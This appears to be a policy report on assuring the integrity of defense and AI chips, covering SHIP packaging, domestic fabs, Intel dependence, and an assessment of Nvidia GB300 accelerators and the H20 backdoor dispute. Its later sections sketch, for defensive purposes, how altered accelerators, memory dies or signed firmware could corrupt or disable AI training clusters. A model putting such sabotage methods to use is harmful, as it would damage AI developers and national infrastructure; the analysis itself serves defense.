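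Splitting a chip into separate dies also has security advantages. Different foundries can make the dies, and a contractor can add the sensitive one at the end, so no single foundry has to see the whole design. But the packaging house becomes more important to security, because it handles every die and could swap one or alter the connections between them. The Air Force panel had already rated packaging a high risk to integrity.

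### What Intel and Qorvo built

In 2019, DoD chose six companies for SHIP's planning phase, which cost roughly $25 million. Intel and Xilinx worked on digital packages, while Qorvo, Northrop Grumman, Keysight and GE Research worked on packages for radio-frequency circuits. In October 2020, DoD awarded Intel and Qorvo $172.7 million for the second phase. Qorvo's agreement was worth up to $75 million, according to Electronics360's *Qorvo, Globalfoundries secure US government electronics contracts* (2020), which would leave about $98 million for Intel.

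Intel's first product, MCP-1, combines an FPGA with dies from other suppliers that convert radio signals to digital data and back. Poonjolai, Jayavelmurugan and colleagues (2023) report in *Intel Agilex Direct Radio Frequency Multi Chip Package* that the converters can take up to 64 billion samples a second. At that speed, a radar can digitize its signal directly and do without several bulky analog components. The Intel and Navy engineers estimate that the package cuts size, weight and power by a factor of up to eight compared with separate parts.

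The dies sit side by side and exchange signals through slivers of silicon embedded in the package beneath their edges. Intel calls each sliver an embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB), and each can carry 250 wires per millimeter of die edge. Other advanced packages put a sheet of silicon under all the dies, but Intel uses the expensive fine wiring only where two dies meet.

Qorvo set up centers in Richardson, Texas, to design, assemble and test radio-frequency packages. Contractors can use them as a service, so they do not need to build their own packaging plants. Qorvo planned to base the work on packaging methods it already used in high volume offshore, according to 3D InCites (2022). That would reduce the technical risk and bring some packaging work back to the United States.

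On April 6, 2023, Intel and Qorvo delivered their first prototypes to BAE Systems, which was to be the first defense contractor to use them in a military program. Intel's chief executive said in NSTXL's *National Security Technology Accelerator Press Release* (2023) that the company's package was six quarters ahead of schedule. BAE received another $22 million in 2024 for a follow-on project to help move the packages into military systems, according to I-Connect007's *BAE Systems to Deliver Advanced Microelectronics to U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (2024).

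Lockheed Martin (2024) tested a second Intel package, MCP-2, in flight as part of an electronic warfare system. The company is also using MCP-2 in a defensive system that it expects the Navy to install on MH-60R helicopters. SHIP has therefore produced hardware that contractors are building into equipment. There is not yet public evidence that RAMP-C or Secure Enclave has done the same.

### The assurance work in SHIP

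SHIP was supposed to provide advanced, "quantifiably assured" packaging. In 2019, a Crane engineer said that the Navy had extensive technical means of assuring the integrity of SHIP's products. The published results are mostly about reliability.

Poonjolai and colleagues put 240 test packages through each of several stress tests, including one with 1,500 temperature cycles between −55 and 125 °C. They also tested samples of MCP-1 itself, and nothing failed in any of the tests. These are good results for a part that may spend decades in an aircraft, but the tests would not detect a hidden circuit that activates only on a rare signal, because heat and humidity would not trigger it.

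By September 2023, five months after BAE received the prototypes, the quantifiable assurance analysis had started, but the engineers had reported no findings about MCP-1. The analysis was to examine threats of tampering and theft and look for gaps in Intel's existing protections.

Elsewhere in the paper, the engineers list Intel's use of US-based design, assembly, test and manufacturing as a benefit to DoD and write, "This provides quantifiable assurance for DoD products." That is a mistake, because quantifiable assurance depends on data about the particular chip and its design and manufacture. An evaluator might also consider the factory's location. However, outside companies supplied the converter dies in MCP-1, so assembly in the United States does not establish who handled every die before it reached Intel.

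NSA's 2026 guide for custom chips would not fill this gap, because its main scope excludes packages with more than one die. The FPGA guides would help with the FPGA in MCP-1, but a program would still need its own way to check the other dies and the connections.

### What a domestic location does and does not prove

Suppose a contractor in Texas designs the radar chip for Intel's 18A process, and Intel makes and packages it in Arizona. The location helps with availability because an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan would not stop Intel's fab, and no foreign government could forbid delivery.

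The location also simplifies the legal problems. Sending an export-controlled design from Texas to Arizona is not an export, although Intel would still have to keep it from foreign nationals on its staff. A US-owned plant is easier to clear for classified work than a foreign one. The program that developed the military GPS receiver chip spent more than two years getting access to a commercial foundry, partly because of export rules. A cleared domestic fab could have saved much of that time.

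Moving the fab to the United States, however, does little to protect a chip's integrity from a malicious design. If a layout engineer in Texas adds a circuit that blanks the display, Intel will faithfully manufacture it in Arizona, as it will a hidden function in third-party IP. The Air Force panel considered design a much riskier stage than wafer fabrication, so this is one of the most likely attacks.

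Moving production from a foreign-owned fab to an American one makes little difference under NSA's criteria, even for attacks at the fab, unless the staff also have clearances. NSA counts both foreign-owned companies and uncleared Americans as easy points of access. Secure Enclave could provide cleared staff, but LoA2 and LoA3 programs would still have to plan for attacks by cleared insiders.

Domestic production probably makes tampering somewhat less likely, because foreign intelligence services should find it harder to recruit or coerce people in Arizona than in their own countries. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and domestic production does not remove the need to check the chips.

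Domestic production makes it easier for DoD to gather evidence about its chips. Cleared government staff can visit the plant, compare the wafer count with the scrap record, and take sample dies to a JFAC laboratory without crossing a border. US courts can also enforce a contract that requires the company to keep its records. But these advantages matter only if DoD requires the checks in its contracts and carries them out. Neither RAMP-C nor SHIP has published results from such checks, and the terms of Secure Enclave are not public.

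### The case for domestic production

The strongest reason for these programs is therefore availability. According to Intel's 2021 figures, more than 80 percent of the world's leading-edge capacity was in Asia, and Brunel estimated that TSMC alone made about 90 percent of advanced chips. If a war cut off Taiwan, commercial buyers would compete for the remaining capacity, and DoD could have trouble getting chips when it needed to replace the weapons it was using up.

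As a partial alternative, DoD could stockpile several years' supply of a finished chip for much less than $3 billion, which might be the better choice for a weapon that needs only 1,000 of them. A stockpile would not help with designs still in development or with unexpected wartime demand. It also would not serve the wider economy, for which the US government wanted domestic production as well.

A domestic fab does not make the whole supply chain domestic. In 2026 Intel reported an industry-wide shortage of substrates, the layered boards on which packaging companies mount dies. SHIP's packages need these boards, which hold their EMIB bridges. A missile program could have finished dies in Arizona and be unable to use them until the substrates arrived.

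### The case against relying on one company

DoD chose Intel for Secure Enclave largely because Pentagon officials insisted on an American company, and Intel was the only American maker of advanced processors. According to *Fortune*, other chipmakers objected, and some people in Washington doubted that DoD should depend on one firm. DoD budget documents quoted by HigherGov list reducing its dependence on sole-source foundries as an aim of the program that sponsored RAMP-C and SHIP.

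The risk looked severe in September 2024. Intel's shares had fallen 61 percent that year, the company was reconsidering its factory plans, and it relied on TSMC to make some of its most advanced processors. Intel has since recovered considerably. It made an operating profit of $1.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and its net loss of nearly $11 billion that quarter came mostly from the rising value of the shares it owed the government.

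The foundry business is still weak and lost $2.1 billion that quarter. Outside customers provided $293 million of its $5.8 billion in revenue, or about 5 percent, up from $22 million a year earlier. Some of the increase may be an accounting effect, because Intel sold 51 percent of Altera, its FPGA business, in September 2025, and any work the foundry does for Altera now counts as outside revenue. Since the sale, a program using MCP-1 or MCP-2 depends on Altera for the FPGA and on Intel for manufacturing.

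Ownership of the fabs has also become more complicated. The investment firm Brookfield owns 49 percent of the company that holds Intel's two newest Arizona fabs. Intel controls how the company uses them and can buy all of their wafers, so Brookfield's stake does not necessarily affect DoD's access. But officials who insisted on an American supplier may want to watch who owns that stake.

GAO warned in 2015 that moving chips out of the former IBM fabs would be slow and expensive. Moving a chip away from 18A would probably be at least as slow and expensive, because designers of 18A chips have to plan for power wires on the back of the wafer. A program that chooses 18A is therefore likely to depend on Intel for the life of that design.

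A second supplier would reduce this risk for DoD as a whole, even if each weapon still used only one. It would also give DoD some bargaining power over price and access to manufacturing records. This would be expensive, because a second foundry would need its own security arrangements and design tools suited to defense work, and DoD's small orders would have to support both foundries. DoD could limit the cost by designing only its most important chips for two processes and accepting a single source for the rest.

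Because DoD insists on an American company, a second source is much harder to find than if it required only an American location. GlobalFoundries earned accreditation while a foreign government's investment fund owned it, so DoD already knows how to deal with foreign ownership. In 2024, TSMC and Samsung were building US plants with CHIPS Act support, and some officials had begun discussing, separately from Secure Enclave, whether the government should buy from such plants.

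## Applying the procedure to an AI accelerator made at TSMC

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, is the largest seller. Outsiders can partly trace the supply chain of one of its current products, the GB300, a module with two Blackwell Ultra graphics processors (GPUs) and one general-purpose processor. The GPUs do nearly all the AI computing. Press reports often use the name "GB300" for the GPU alone.

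A DoD program that wanted this GPU could not get it from an accredited foundry, because the most advanced accredited process is 12 nm. In 2023 Coleman found no plan to accredit anything finer. The program would be buying an off-the-shelf part, and NSA has published no guide for those, so it would have to use the method for custom chips and determine how much of it still applied.

### Who makes the parts

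Nvidia designs the GPU, and TSMC makes its dies on a 4 nm process. Each GPU has two large dies that work as a single processor and have 208 billion transistors in total. The same package holds eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. Each stack has 12 thin memory dies, wired together vertically, on top of a base die that exchanges data with the GPU. The package therefore contains at least 106 pieces of silicon, 104 of which come from a memory company.

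The South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung and the US company Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2026 Nvidia announced a multiyear technology partnership with SK hynix, but it covers next-generation memory, so it does not show which company made the memory in a particular GB300.

TSMC joins the dies in Taiwan by a method called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), which places them side by side on a layer of very fine wiring. It has two packaging plants in mass production in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, and plans three more there, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*.

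Companies test dies on the wafer before packaging, because one bad die could waste all the others in the package. They then test the finished package. This final test probably happens in Taiwan too, since shipping faulty packages abroad would waste money.

| Step | Company | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States and offices abroad |
| GPU dies | TSMC | Taiwan and Arizona |
| Memory | SK hynix, Samsung or Micron | Mainly East Asia |
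| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Final test | TSMC or a contractor | Probably Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Wistron and others | Texas and elsewhere |

### What TSMC makes in Arizona

TSMC has committed $265 billion to a complex in Phoenix, Arizona. It broke ground on a fifth fab there on December 4, 2026, but only the first fab makes chips, according to *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026). *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) and *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (Phoenix Business Journal, 2026) give more details of the schedule.

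| Site | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| First fab | Has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024 |
| Second fab | Building finished; equipment due to start arriving in late 2026; 3 nm production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | Equipment due in September 2027; production at 2 nm and finer planned by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Early construction began by April 2026 |
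| Fifth fab | Ground broken; no production date |
| First packaging plant | Early construction began by April 2026 |

*TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers* (Marquez, 2025) reported that the first fab was increasing its output of wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by October 2025. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report that the fab had made some of the first GB300 GPUs by July 2026. TSMC still had to send the dies to Taiwan for packaging. Foxconn has built a factory in Houston for GB300 servers, so some of these dies may cross the Pacific twice before they reach an American data center.

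For now, the Arizona fab therefore makes the chain of custody longer. A die made in Taiwan stays on the island until it is part of a finished package, while one made in Phoenix first has to pass through airports, customs and freight companies, where someone could steal or swap it. If a war cut off Taiwan, the Arizona fab could keep making wafers, but nobody could turn them into GB300s until a suitable packaging line was running elsewhere.

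To try to close this gap, TSMC signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 with Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand advanced packaging and testing in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). TSMC would buy these services from Amkor, so a GPU made and packaged entirely in the United States might involve one more company than one made in Taiwan.

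Nvidia's newest GPUs, sold in systems called Vera Rubin, use a 3 nm process, so their dies will have to come from Taiwan until at least the second half of 2027. According to the City of Phoenix's *tsmc announces additional 100 billion investment in arizona*, about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and finer is expected to be in Arizona once TSMC finishes its announced fabs. Most of the rest would be in Taiwan.

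### How many GPUs Nvidia sells

Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, but did not say how many GPUs it had shipped. That rate is about $430 billion a year, so if each GPU brings in $50,000 to $100,000, including its share of the server and network, Nvidia sells between 4 and 9 million a year. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that about $20 billion of the quarter's revenue came from Vera Rubin. At the same revenue per GPU, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 GPUs in the product's first quarter.

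These figures rest on assumed prices and could easily be off by a factor of two. Five million chips a year is a reasonable round number, 5,000 times the lifetime order of a weapons program that needs 1,000 chips.

### Grading a training cluster

A frontier training cluster is a set of linked accelerators, often 100,000 or more, on which a company trains a leading AI model. Its grade depends on how much harm its failure or subversion would cause.

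If the accelerator failed, the harm would usually be limited. Engineers save copies of a model as they train it, so they could resume training on other machines, and models already in use run elsewhere. Subversion would be worse because an adversary could steal the model or alter it, and any copies of an altered model would have the same faults. The grade therefore depends mostly on who relies on the models.

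| Who relies on the cluster's models | Likely grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers and ordinary businesses | LoA1 at most | Theft or sabotage harms US property, but DoD can still operate |
| A few defense systems, with a substitute ready | LoA2 | The harm could be serious, but backups can take over |
| Many defense systems, with no substitute | LoA3 | One altered model could disrupt them all |

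The last row is a cautious reading, because a flawed model might not stop essential operations. But LoA2 excludes failures that spread across many defense systems, and a flaw in a shared model would be present from the start in every system that used it.

The grade could also rise after the company buys its hardware. Suppose a company builds a cluster to train consumer chatbots and two years later uses it for a model that DoD needs. Nobody would have collected LoA3 evidence about the accelerators, and the factories might have deleted some of the records by then. A company that expects government work would do better to ask for the evidence while TSMC is making the chips.

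### Why every accelerator gets the same grade

A single accelerator seems unimportant because, if one of 100,000 fails, the operators replace it and resume from the last saved copy. Under NSA's criticality table, a component whose failure has a negligible effect needs only LoA1, even in an LoA3 system.

The rule on connected components overrides this, because the accelerators in a training cluster have trusted relationships and unfiltered connections with one another. In the simplest form of training, every accelerator holds a copy of the model and studies different examples. Each one calculates a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the model's numbers (its weights). The cluster averages the gradients and applies the result to every copy:

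new weights = old weights − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of accelerators, *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are their gradients, and *η* sets the size of each step. An altered accelerator can change the model on all the others by sending a false gradient. Averaging dilutes the change, but it can compensate by sending larger numbers. With 10,000 accelerators, it could add 10 to one entry in its own gradient to raise that entry in the average by 0.001.

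A limit on each accelerator's contribution could work as a filter. If the cluster rejected any gradient entry outside −1 to 1, one chip could shift the average by no more than 0.0002. However, the check has to happen outside the suspect chip. In one common method, each accelerator adds its gradient to a running total and passes the total on, so no other device sees a single chip's contribution. The limit also wouldn't stop an attacker who made small changes at every step.

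Large models are also too big for one accelerator, so engineers split them across several, and one chip's output becomes the next chip's input with no averaging. In Nvidia's standard rack, 72 GPUs can read and write each other's memory directly. Engineers could put filters between the cluster and the outside world, but filters between the accelerators would slow the exchange of data that makes the cluster useful.

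Every accelerator in an LoA3 cluster therefore needs LoA3. The general-purpose processors, network switches and management chips that share unfiltered connections with the accelerators need it too, and the controllers that supply power may as well.

The uniform grade is less expensive than it sounds because all 100,000 GPUs have the same design, so one design review covers them all. Evidence about the packaging, keys and delivery of one GPU doesn't cover the others, since someone could tamper with a single unit at any of those stages.

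### Which attackers count

Even at LoA1, a program would have to plan for an attacker at almost every company in the chain. TSMC, SK hynix, Samsung and Foxconn are foreign-owned, and most of Nvidia's American staff presumably have no clearances, so NSA would count all of them as easy points of access. It also counts a group of associated foreign nationals in an American company's overseas office as one easy point, and Nvidia has design offices in countries such as Israel and India.

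The other criteria narrow the list. An engineer at Nvidia could probably add a hidden circuit to the source code, with a trigger that the attacker controls, in less than six person-years, which would make it an LoA1 attack. Someone at TSMC would start from the finished layout and have to work out what billions of unlabeled transistors do before adding anything as precise. This could well take more than six person-years, which would make it an LoA2 attack. Crude sabotage at TSMC, such as making the wires wear out early, would take less work but count only at LoA3.

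### The evidence at each stage

The table below applies the procedure to the GB300's GPU. The entries on access are judgments about normal commercial practice, not terms from Nvidia's contracts.

| Stage | Evidence | Who holds it | Could an outside reviewer see it? | What it could rule out | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Source code, change history, review notes | Nvidia | Only if Nvidia agrees | Changes that nobody approved | Malicious changes that reviewers missed |
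| Licensed circuits and design tools | Supplier documents, tool reports | The suppliers and Nvidia | Only if each supplier agrees | The wrong version of a licensed circuit | Hidden functions inside the right version |
| Masks | Approved layout, images of the masks | Nvidia and TSMC | Only if both agree | A mask that differs from the layout | Changes already in the layout |
| Wafer fabrication | Machine logs, wafer counts, measurements | TSMC | Only if TSMC agrees, and probably Nvidia | Odd treatment of particular lots | Changes to every lot; forged logs |
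| Memory | Design files, production logs | The memory company | Only if that company agrees | Unapproved changes to the memory | Hidden functions in the approved base die |
| Packaging | Die identities, scrap records, X-ray images | TSMC | Records only with consent; a buyer can X-ray its own units | Missing dies and crude substitutes | A good substitute with a copied identity |
| Testing | Test programs and results for each die | Nvidia and the test company | Only if they agree | Ordinary defects | Circuits that wait for a rare signal |
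| Firmware and keys | Source code, signatures, startup reports | Nvidia; owners can read the reports | Reports yes, source code only with consent | Firmware that Nvidia did not sign | Malicious firmware that it did sign |
| Assembly and delivery | Serial numbers, shipping records | Server maker and buyer | Yes, if the buyer agrees | Lost or exchanged units | Tampering that leaves the serial number alone |
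| Use | Error logs, power readings, repeated calculations | The cluster's owner | Yes, if the owner agrees | A chip that visibly disagrees with the others | A fault that every chip shares |

A buyer can gather the evidence in the last two rows on its own, along with the startup reports and the X-rays. For everything earlier, it depends on companies that have good commercial reasons to refuse to share their evidence. Design is the biggest gap, because the Air Force panel rated it a high risk to integrity and Nvidia holds nearly all the evidence.

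The buyer owns the finished chip and needs no company's permission to take it apart. But a laboratory that imaged the GPU would have no approved layout to compare it with. The chip's size is another problem. At the speed DARPA required in the first phase of its TRUST program, checking one of the two dies would take about 57,000 years of combined human and machine time. Modern equipment is presumably much faster, but it would have to be enormously faster for the check to be practical.

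The GPU contains more than a hundred copies of the same processor core, so software could compare the copies and flag any that differ. The laboratory could also compare a die from Arizona with one from Taiwan. Neither comparison would reveal a circuit that Nvidia's own design files include in every core on every chip, but together they could expose many changes to the masks.

Startup reports are the most useful evidence that an owner can collect from every unit. Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs support confidential computing, which is meant to protect a customer's data from the operator of the machine. With this feature, the GPU proves its identity with a secret key and reports a fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded. The owner can compare that fingerprint with the one Nvidia publishes. According to Nvidia, Apple uses GPUs with this feature in its cloud AI service.

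The report comes from the hardware under suspicion. If someone has replaced the firmware, the fingerprint will normally differ. But a GPU with a hidden circuit could run approved firmware and send a truthful report. A circuit that interfered with the reporting hardware could also make it send a false one.

### What carries over from defense chips

The method based on production data suits TSMC's highly automated fabs better than it suits most accredited ones. Intel and GlobalFoundries already recorded nearly everything that DoD requested in the RAMP pilot, and TSMC, which competes with both, very probably records at least as much.

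Nvidia probably already receives some of the data, because a company that buys millions of dies wants to know why some of them fail and has the engineers to study the data. DoD had to persuade foundries to share data for a handful of pilot wafers. For an accelerator, much of the exchange between designer and foundry already takes place, and the difficulty is getting the data to anyone else.

High volume also gives an evaluator much more to compare. The radar chip in the earlier examples had a single lot of 10 wafers, so the evaluator could compare it only with other customers' chips. At about 65 large dies per wafer and two dies per GPU, making five million GPUs a year takes more than 150,000 wafers, even if every die works. An evaluator could learn what normal production looks like and notice if one machine or one shift produced something different.

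However, the large number of chips would not reduce the share of false alarms. If harmless delays affect 63 percent of lots, as in the earlier example, they would affect about 8,000 of the GPU wafers a month. Evaluators would have to decide in advance which anomalies an engineer should investigate.

The cost of a design review is spread over all the chips made from that design. If a thorough review of the design and masks costs $100 million, it adds $20 to each GPU in a year's production of five million, which is trivial for a product that costs tens of thousands of dollars. The same review would add $100,000 to the price of each radar chip. AI accelerators are therefore better candidates for expensive checks than most of the chips DoD designed those checks for.

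Cluster owners can also check chips after delivery by running the same calculation on two accelerators and comparing the answers, which few weapons allow. Operators of large clusters already test for defective processors that make silent errors, and the same tests could catch a chip that someone had altered to give false results. Pairing a GPU from Arizona with one from Taiwan would tell the owner more, since an attack at one fab might not affect the other. But two GPUs with the same hidden circuit would give matching answers, and a dormant circuit would not affect the answers until triggered.

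### What does not carry over

NSA's guide for custom chips mainly covers packages with one die, but this GPU's package has more than a hundred. A reviewer who accepted the two GPU dies would still know nothing about the memory. All the model's weights pass through the HBM, and the base die under each stack could, in principle, alter them on the way. Memory systems add check bits to stored data to detect random errors, but a malicious base die could calculate new check bits to match the altered data, unless the GPU kept its own secret check.

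Using the memory to steal a model would be harder than using it to damage one, because the stack connects to the outside only through the GPU. A memory company's staff would also struggle to tell which of the billions of numbers passing through mattered. These obstacles make theft less likely, but Nvidia's and TSMC's evidence about the GPU's own dies would not rule it out.

Another difference is that an accelerator cannot run without firmware, which the custom-chip guide leaves out. Nvidia issues firmware updates for years, but the evidence from the factory only describes the chip as it was when it left. An attacker who obtained Nvidia's signing key could sign malicious firmware for every compatible GPU whose owner installed it, without access to a factory. A reviewer would have to check each update, or the owner would have to delay updates and leave known flaws unfixed in the meantime.

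Nvidia also owns the design. A weapons program that orders a custom chip can demand the source code in the contract, although licensed circuits still caused problems in the GPS program. According to Coleman, DoD has no influence over how companies develop off-the-shelf parts. The panel's chart for such parts goes straight from DoD's requirements to buying the product, then to loading software and installing it, without dividing the manufacturer's work into stages.

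The GPS program protected its chip by sending the foundry a design with the military functions left blank. An accelerator has no such function to leave out. An adversary wants it for its ordinary ability to multiply large sets of numbers quickly, and the foundry has to build all the circuits that do this. The buyer's secrets are the model and the training data, which are loaded later. The buyer can encrypt them in storage and on the network, but the accelerator has to decrypt them to use them.

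Anonymity protects the GB300 less than it protects an ordinary commercial part, because nearly every GB300 goes to a large AI data center. An attacker who altered GPUs at random would have a good chance of reaching some leading AI developer, but might still struggle to reach a particular one.

The individual units are the hardest to check. Suppose someone at a packaging plant altered 10 of a cluster's 100,000 GPUs, and only destructive inspection could find them. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the owner would have to destroy about 26,000 GPUs, worth at least $1.3 billion at $50,000 each. If only one GPU had been altered, the owner would have to destroy 95,000 to have the same chance of finding it. Since one altered GPU may be enough to corrupt a training run, sampling is almost useless. The owner would have to rely on checks that leave the chip intact, such as X-rays,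 die identities and startup reports.

### Is the wafer fab the wrong place to worry?

The Air Force panel rated tampering at mask making and wafer fabrication unlikely, and Coleman writes that it would be "extremely difficult" for an adversary to make an undetected change there. The panel was considering advanced chips of the same general type as Nvidia's, so the technical reasoning should apply to TSMC's 4 nm process. Its assessment suggests that people who worry about AI chips from Taiwan are often mistaken to focus on the TSMC fab.

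But it made those ratings for DoD's custom chips, and the panel itself says that the likelihood of an attack depends partly on its value to the adversary. A foreign government could gain far more from a hidden circuit in the chips that train most of the world's leading AI models than from disabling one radar. A rating of "low" for a military chip may therefore be too low for an accelerator.

A more valuable target doesn't automatically change the order of the stages, because it attracts attackers to design and packaging too. It changes the order only if some attacks become worthwhile that were previously too expensive. A simple model shows how this could happen. Let *V* be what an attacker would gain by altering every chip, *r* the share of chips that an attack reaches, *s* its chance of success, and *c* its cost. If the gain is proportional to the number of chips altered, the expected profit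 is *srV* − *c*. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

| Attack | *s* | *r* | *c* | Profit if *V* is $1 billion | Profit if *V* is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap dies at packaging | 50% | 1% | $1 million | $4 million | $49 million |
| Alter a set of masks | 5% | 50% | $100 million | −$75 million | $150 million |
| Alter the design | 20% | 100% | $50 million | $150 million | $1.95 billion |

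The mask attack loses money on the less valuable target, and the attacker would prefer packaging. On the more valuable target, the mask attack earns three times as much as packaging. The two attacks earn the same amount when *V* is about $5 billion. So the panel's ranking of packaging above the fab could be right for a radar chip and wrong for an accelerator, even if the panel judged the difficulty of each attack correctly.

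In this example, altering the design is still the attacker's best choice at both values. That result depends on the invented numbers, but the reason for it is fairly robust. A change to the design reaches every chip, and later comparisons with the approved files do not reveal it. An attacker who could alter either the design or a mask would therefore usually choose the design. Stealing the key that signs Nvidia's firmware could have a similar reach and would leave no trace in the silicon. The high value of AI chips is a reason to scrutinize the fab more closely, but it is an even stronger reason to scrutinize Nvidia.

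An altered mask set would also affect only some of the dies, because TSMC needs more than one set to make millions of them, and its fabs in Taiwan and Arizona can't share a set while both are printing wafers. Suppose TSMC uses ten sets equally and someone has altered one, so that 10 percent of the dies carry the change. An inspector who picked dies at random would need to examine 29 for a 95 percent chance of finding it. If TSMC's records showed which set had printed each die, ten would be enough, one from each set. Both numbers assume perfect inspection, which is optimistic for a die with 104 billion transistors.

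Tampering on this scale is also risky for the attacker. NSA notes that attacks on large numbers of parts or whole device families have a significant likelihood of discovery. Thousands of engineers study how Nvidia's GPUs behave, and competitors and specialist laboratories take them apart. The evidence would remain in the chips, in data centers worldwide. TSMC could lose its customers if one of them found a hidden circuit, so its managers have a strong reason to prevent tampering, although an insider working for a foreign intelligence service would not share that concern.

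The model's assumption that an attacker gains in proportion to the number of chips altered is weak for a training cluster, because one altered accelerator can affect the weights on all the others. An attacker who wants to corrupt one developer's model may therefore need only a few altered GPUs in the developer's cluster, and the easiest time to introduce them is during packaging, server assembly or delivery. A mask attack would alter far more chips than the attacker needs and increase the chance of discovery.

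To shut down most of a country's AI computing at the start of a war, an attacker would need to tamper with many accelerators and have a way to trigger them. The owner could block a signal sent directly over the network, but accelerators also process text and images from strangers, so a chosen phrase might serve as the signal. This would be difficult because software turns the phrase into numbers that depend on the model. The attacker would have to design a circuit years in advance that could recognize the phrase in models nobody had built yet. Malicious firmware could do this much more flexibly than a fixed circuit.

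The panel was therefore probably right that the wafer fab is not the first place to spend money, even for AI chips. Design and firmware are better places to look for an attack that affects every cluster, and packaging and delivery are better places to look for one aimed at a single cluster. But the panel was setting priorities for DoD's limited budget, and production of five million GPUs a year can support a larger one. Comparing each mask set with the approved layout and taking apart one die made from each set would cost very little per GPU, but Nvidia and TSMC would have to allow it.

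## Who could require the evidence, and what it would cost

A buyer can see most of the evidence about an Nvidia GPU only if Nvidia, TSMC and the memory companies agree to show it. Governments and large customers can pressure these companies, but those with the most reason to want the evidence often have little power to get it.

### DoD and Congress

DoD would buy accelerators as off-the-shelf parts, and its orders are small. Buying 50,000 GPUs a year would account for 1 percent of an annual output of five million. Nvidia could reject DoD's conditions and sell the chips to someone else.

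DoD may have more influence as a customer of the companies that use GPUs. If it pays for access to an AI model, its contract could require the developer to obtain evidence about the accelerators that trained the model. The developer would pass the requirement to its cloud provider, which would pass it to Nvidia, and Nvidia to TSMC and the memory companies. Nvidia would find it harder to refuse a condition attached to a cloud company's order for a million GPUs. But any company in the chain could refuse, and a developer might give up a defense contract worth much less than its commercial business.

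Government buyers would also have more influence if they all asked for the same data. Coleman recommends that DoD, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy standardize their requests, so that a chipmaker doesn't have to prepare different data in a different format for each program.

Congress could make the evidence a legal condition of selling accelerators. Section 224 already covers DoD's off-the-shelf parts, but not the chips in private clusters. A broader law would apply directly to Nvidia and to TSMC's Arizona fab, but would affect factories in Taiwan and South Korea mainly through conditions on what Nvidia may sell in the United States.

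The government could also use subsidies. Coleman wanted it to use CHIPS Act money to encourage chipmakers to offer overlays and give access to their data. The best time to make this a condition is before the government agrees to pay, but TSMC already had CHIPS Act support for its Arizona plants by 2024.

In May 2025, Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to carry mechanisms for detecting smuggling. The bill would not give buyers any evidence about the functions already on the chip. It had not advanced by that August (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*).

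### China's demand for proof

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China about two weeks earlier. Tang reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who had said Nvidia's technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling chips was mature. It also pointed to the calls in Congress for tracking.

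China's cyberspace regulator told Nvidia to explain itself and submit "relevant proof materials" (China Daily, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). A commentary in People's Daily, the state newspaper, then called for "convincing security proofs" (Dunya News, *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*). Another state-media account claimed that a hardware backdoor could shut down Nvidia's H20 chips remotely (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*).

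Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 NSA encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in it that could have let others tamper with the system.

This is a good argument that Nvidia should not build a backdoor, but weak evidence that a particular chip has none. Nvidia said that security should come from internal testing, independent validation and compliance with standards, but its post included no test results or design data for the H20. The Chinese accusation was no better supported in these reports. Nvidia's ability to build a tracking chip doesn't show that it put tracking in the H20.

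The regulator could run some H20s on an isolated network and watch for unexpected messages. That might reveal a chip that regularly transmitted its location, but not a kill switch activated only by a signal. The regulator's experts would need Nvidia's source code and chip layout to look for a kill switch, and US export rules would probably prevent Nvidia from sharing them. The experts would also need a way to check that the chips matched the files.

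China had leverage because Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s there. But it also wants its own chip industry to grow, so it may have had reasons besides security for the accusation. An allied government would find it easier to get a license to see the designs, but most allies buy fewer chips and so have less leverage.

### Cloud companies that design their own chips

Google and Amazon design some of their own AI accelerators, so they already have much of the design evidence that a buyer of Nvidia's GPUs lacks. Google could have a second team review its chip's source code and compare the final layout with the approved files. A chip designer is also the foundry's customer, so it can ask for production data when it negotiates the order.

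This removes the biggest obstacle to a design review, but others remain. The chips still contain licensed circuits and high-bandwidth memory from other companies. The reviewers would also work for the company that designed the chip, which would not want to announce that one of its engineers had sabotaged it.

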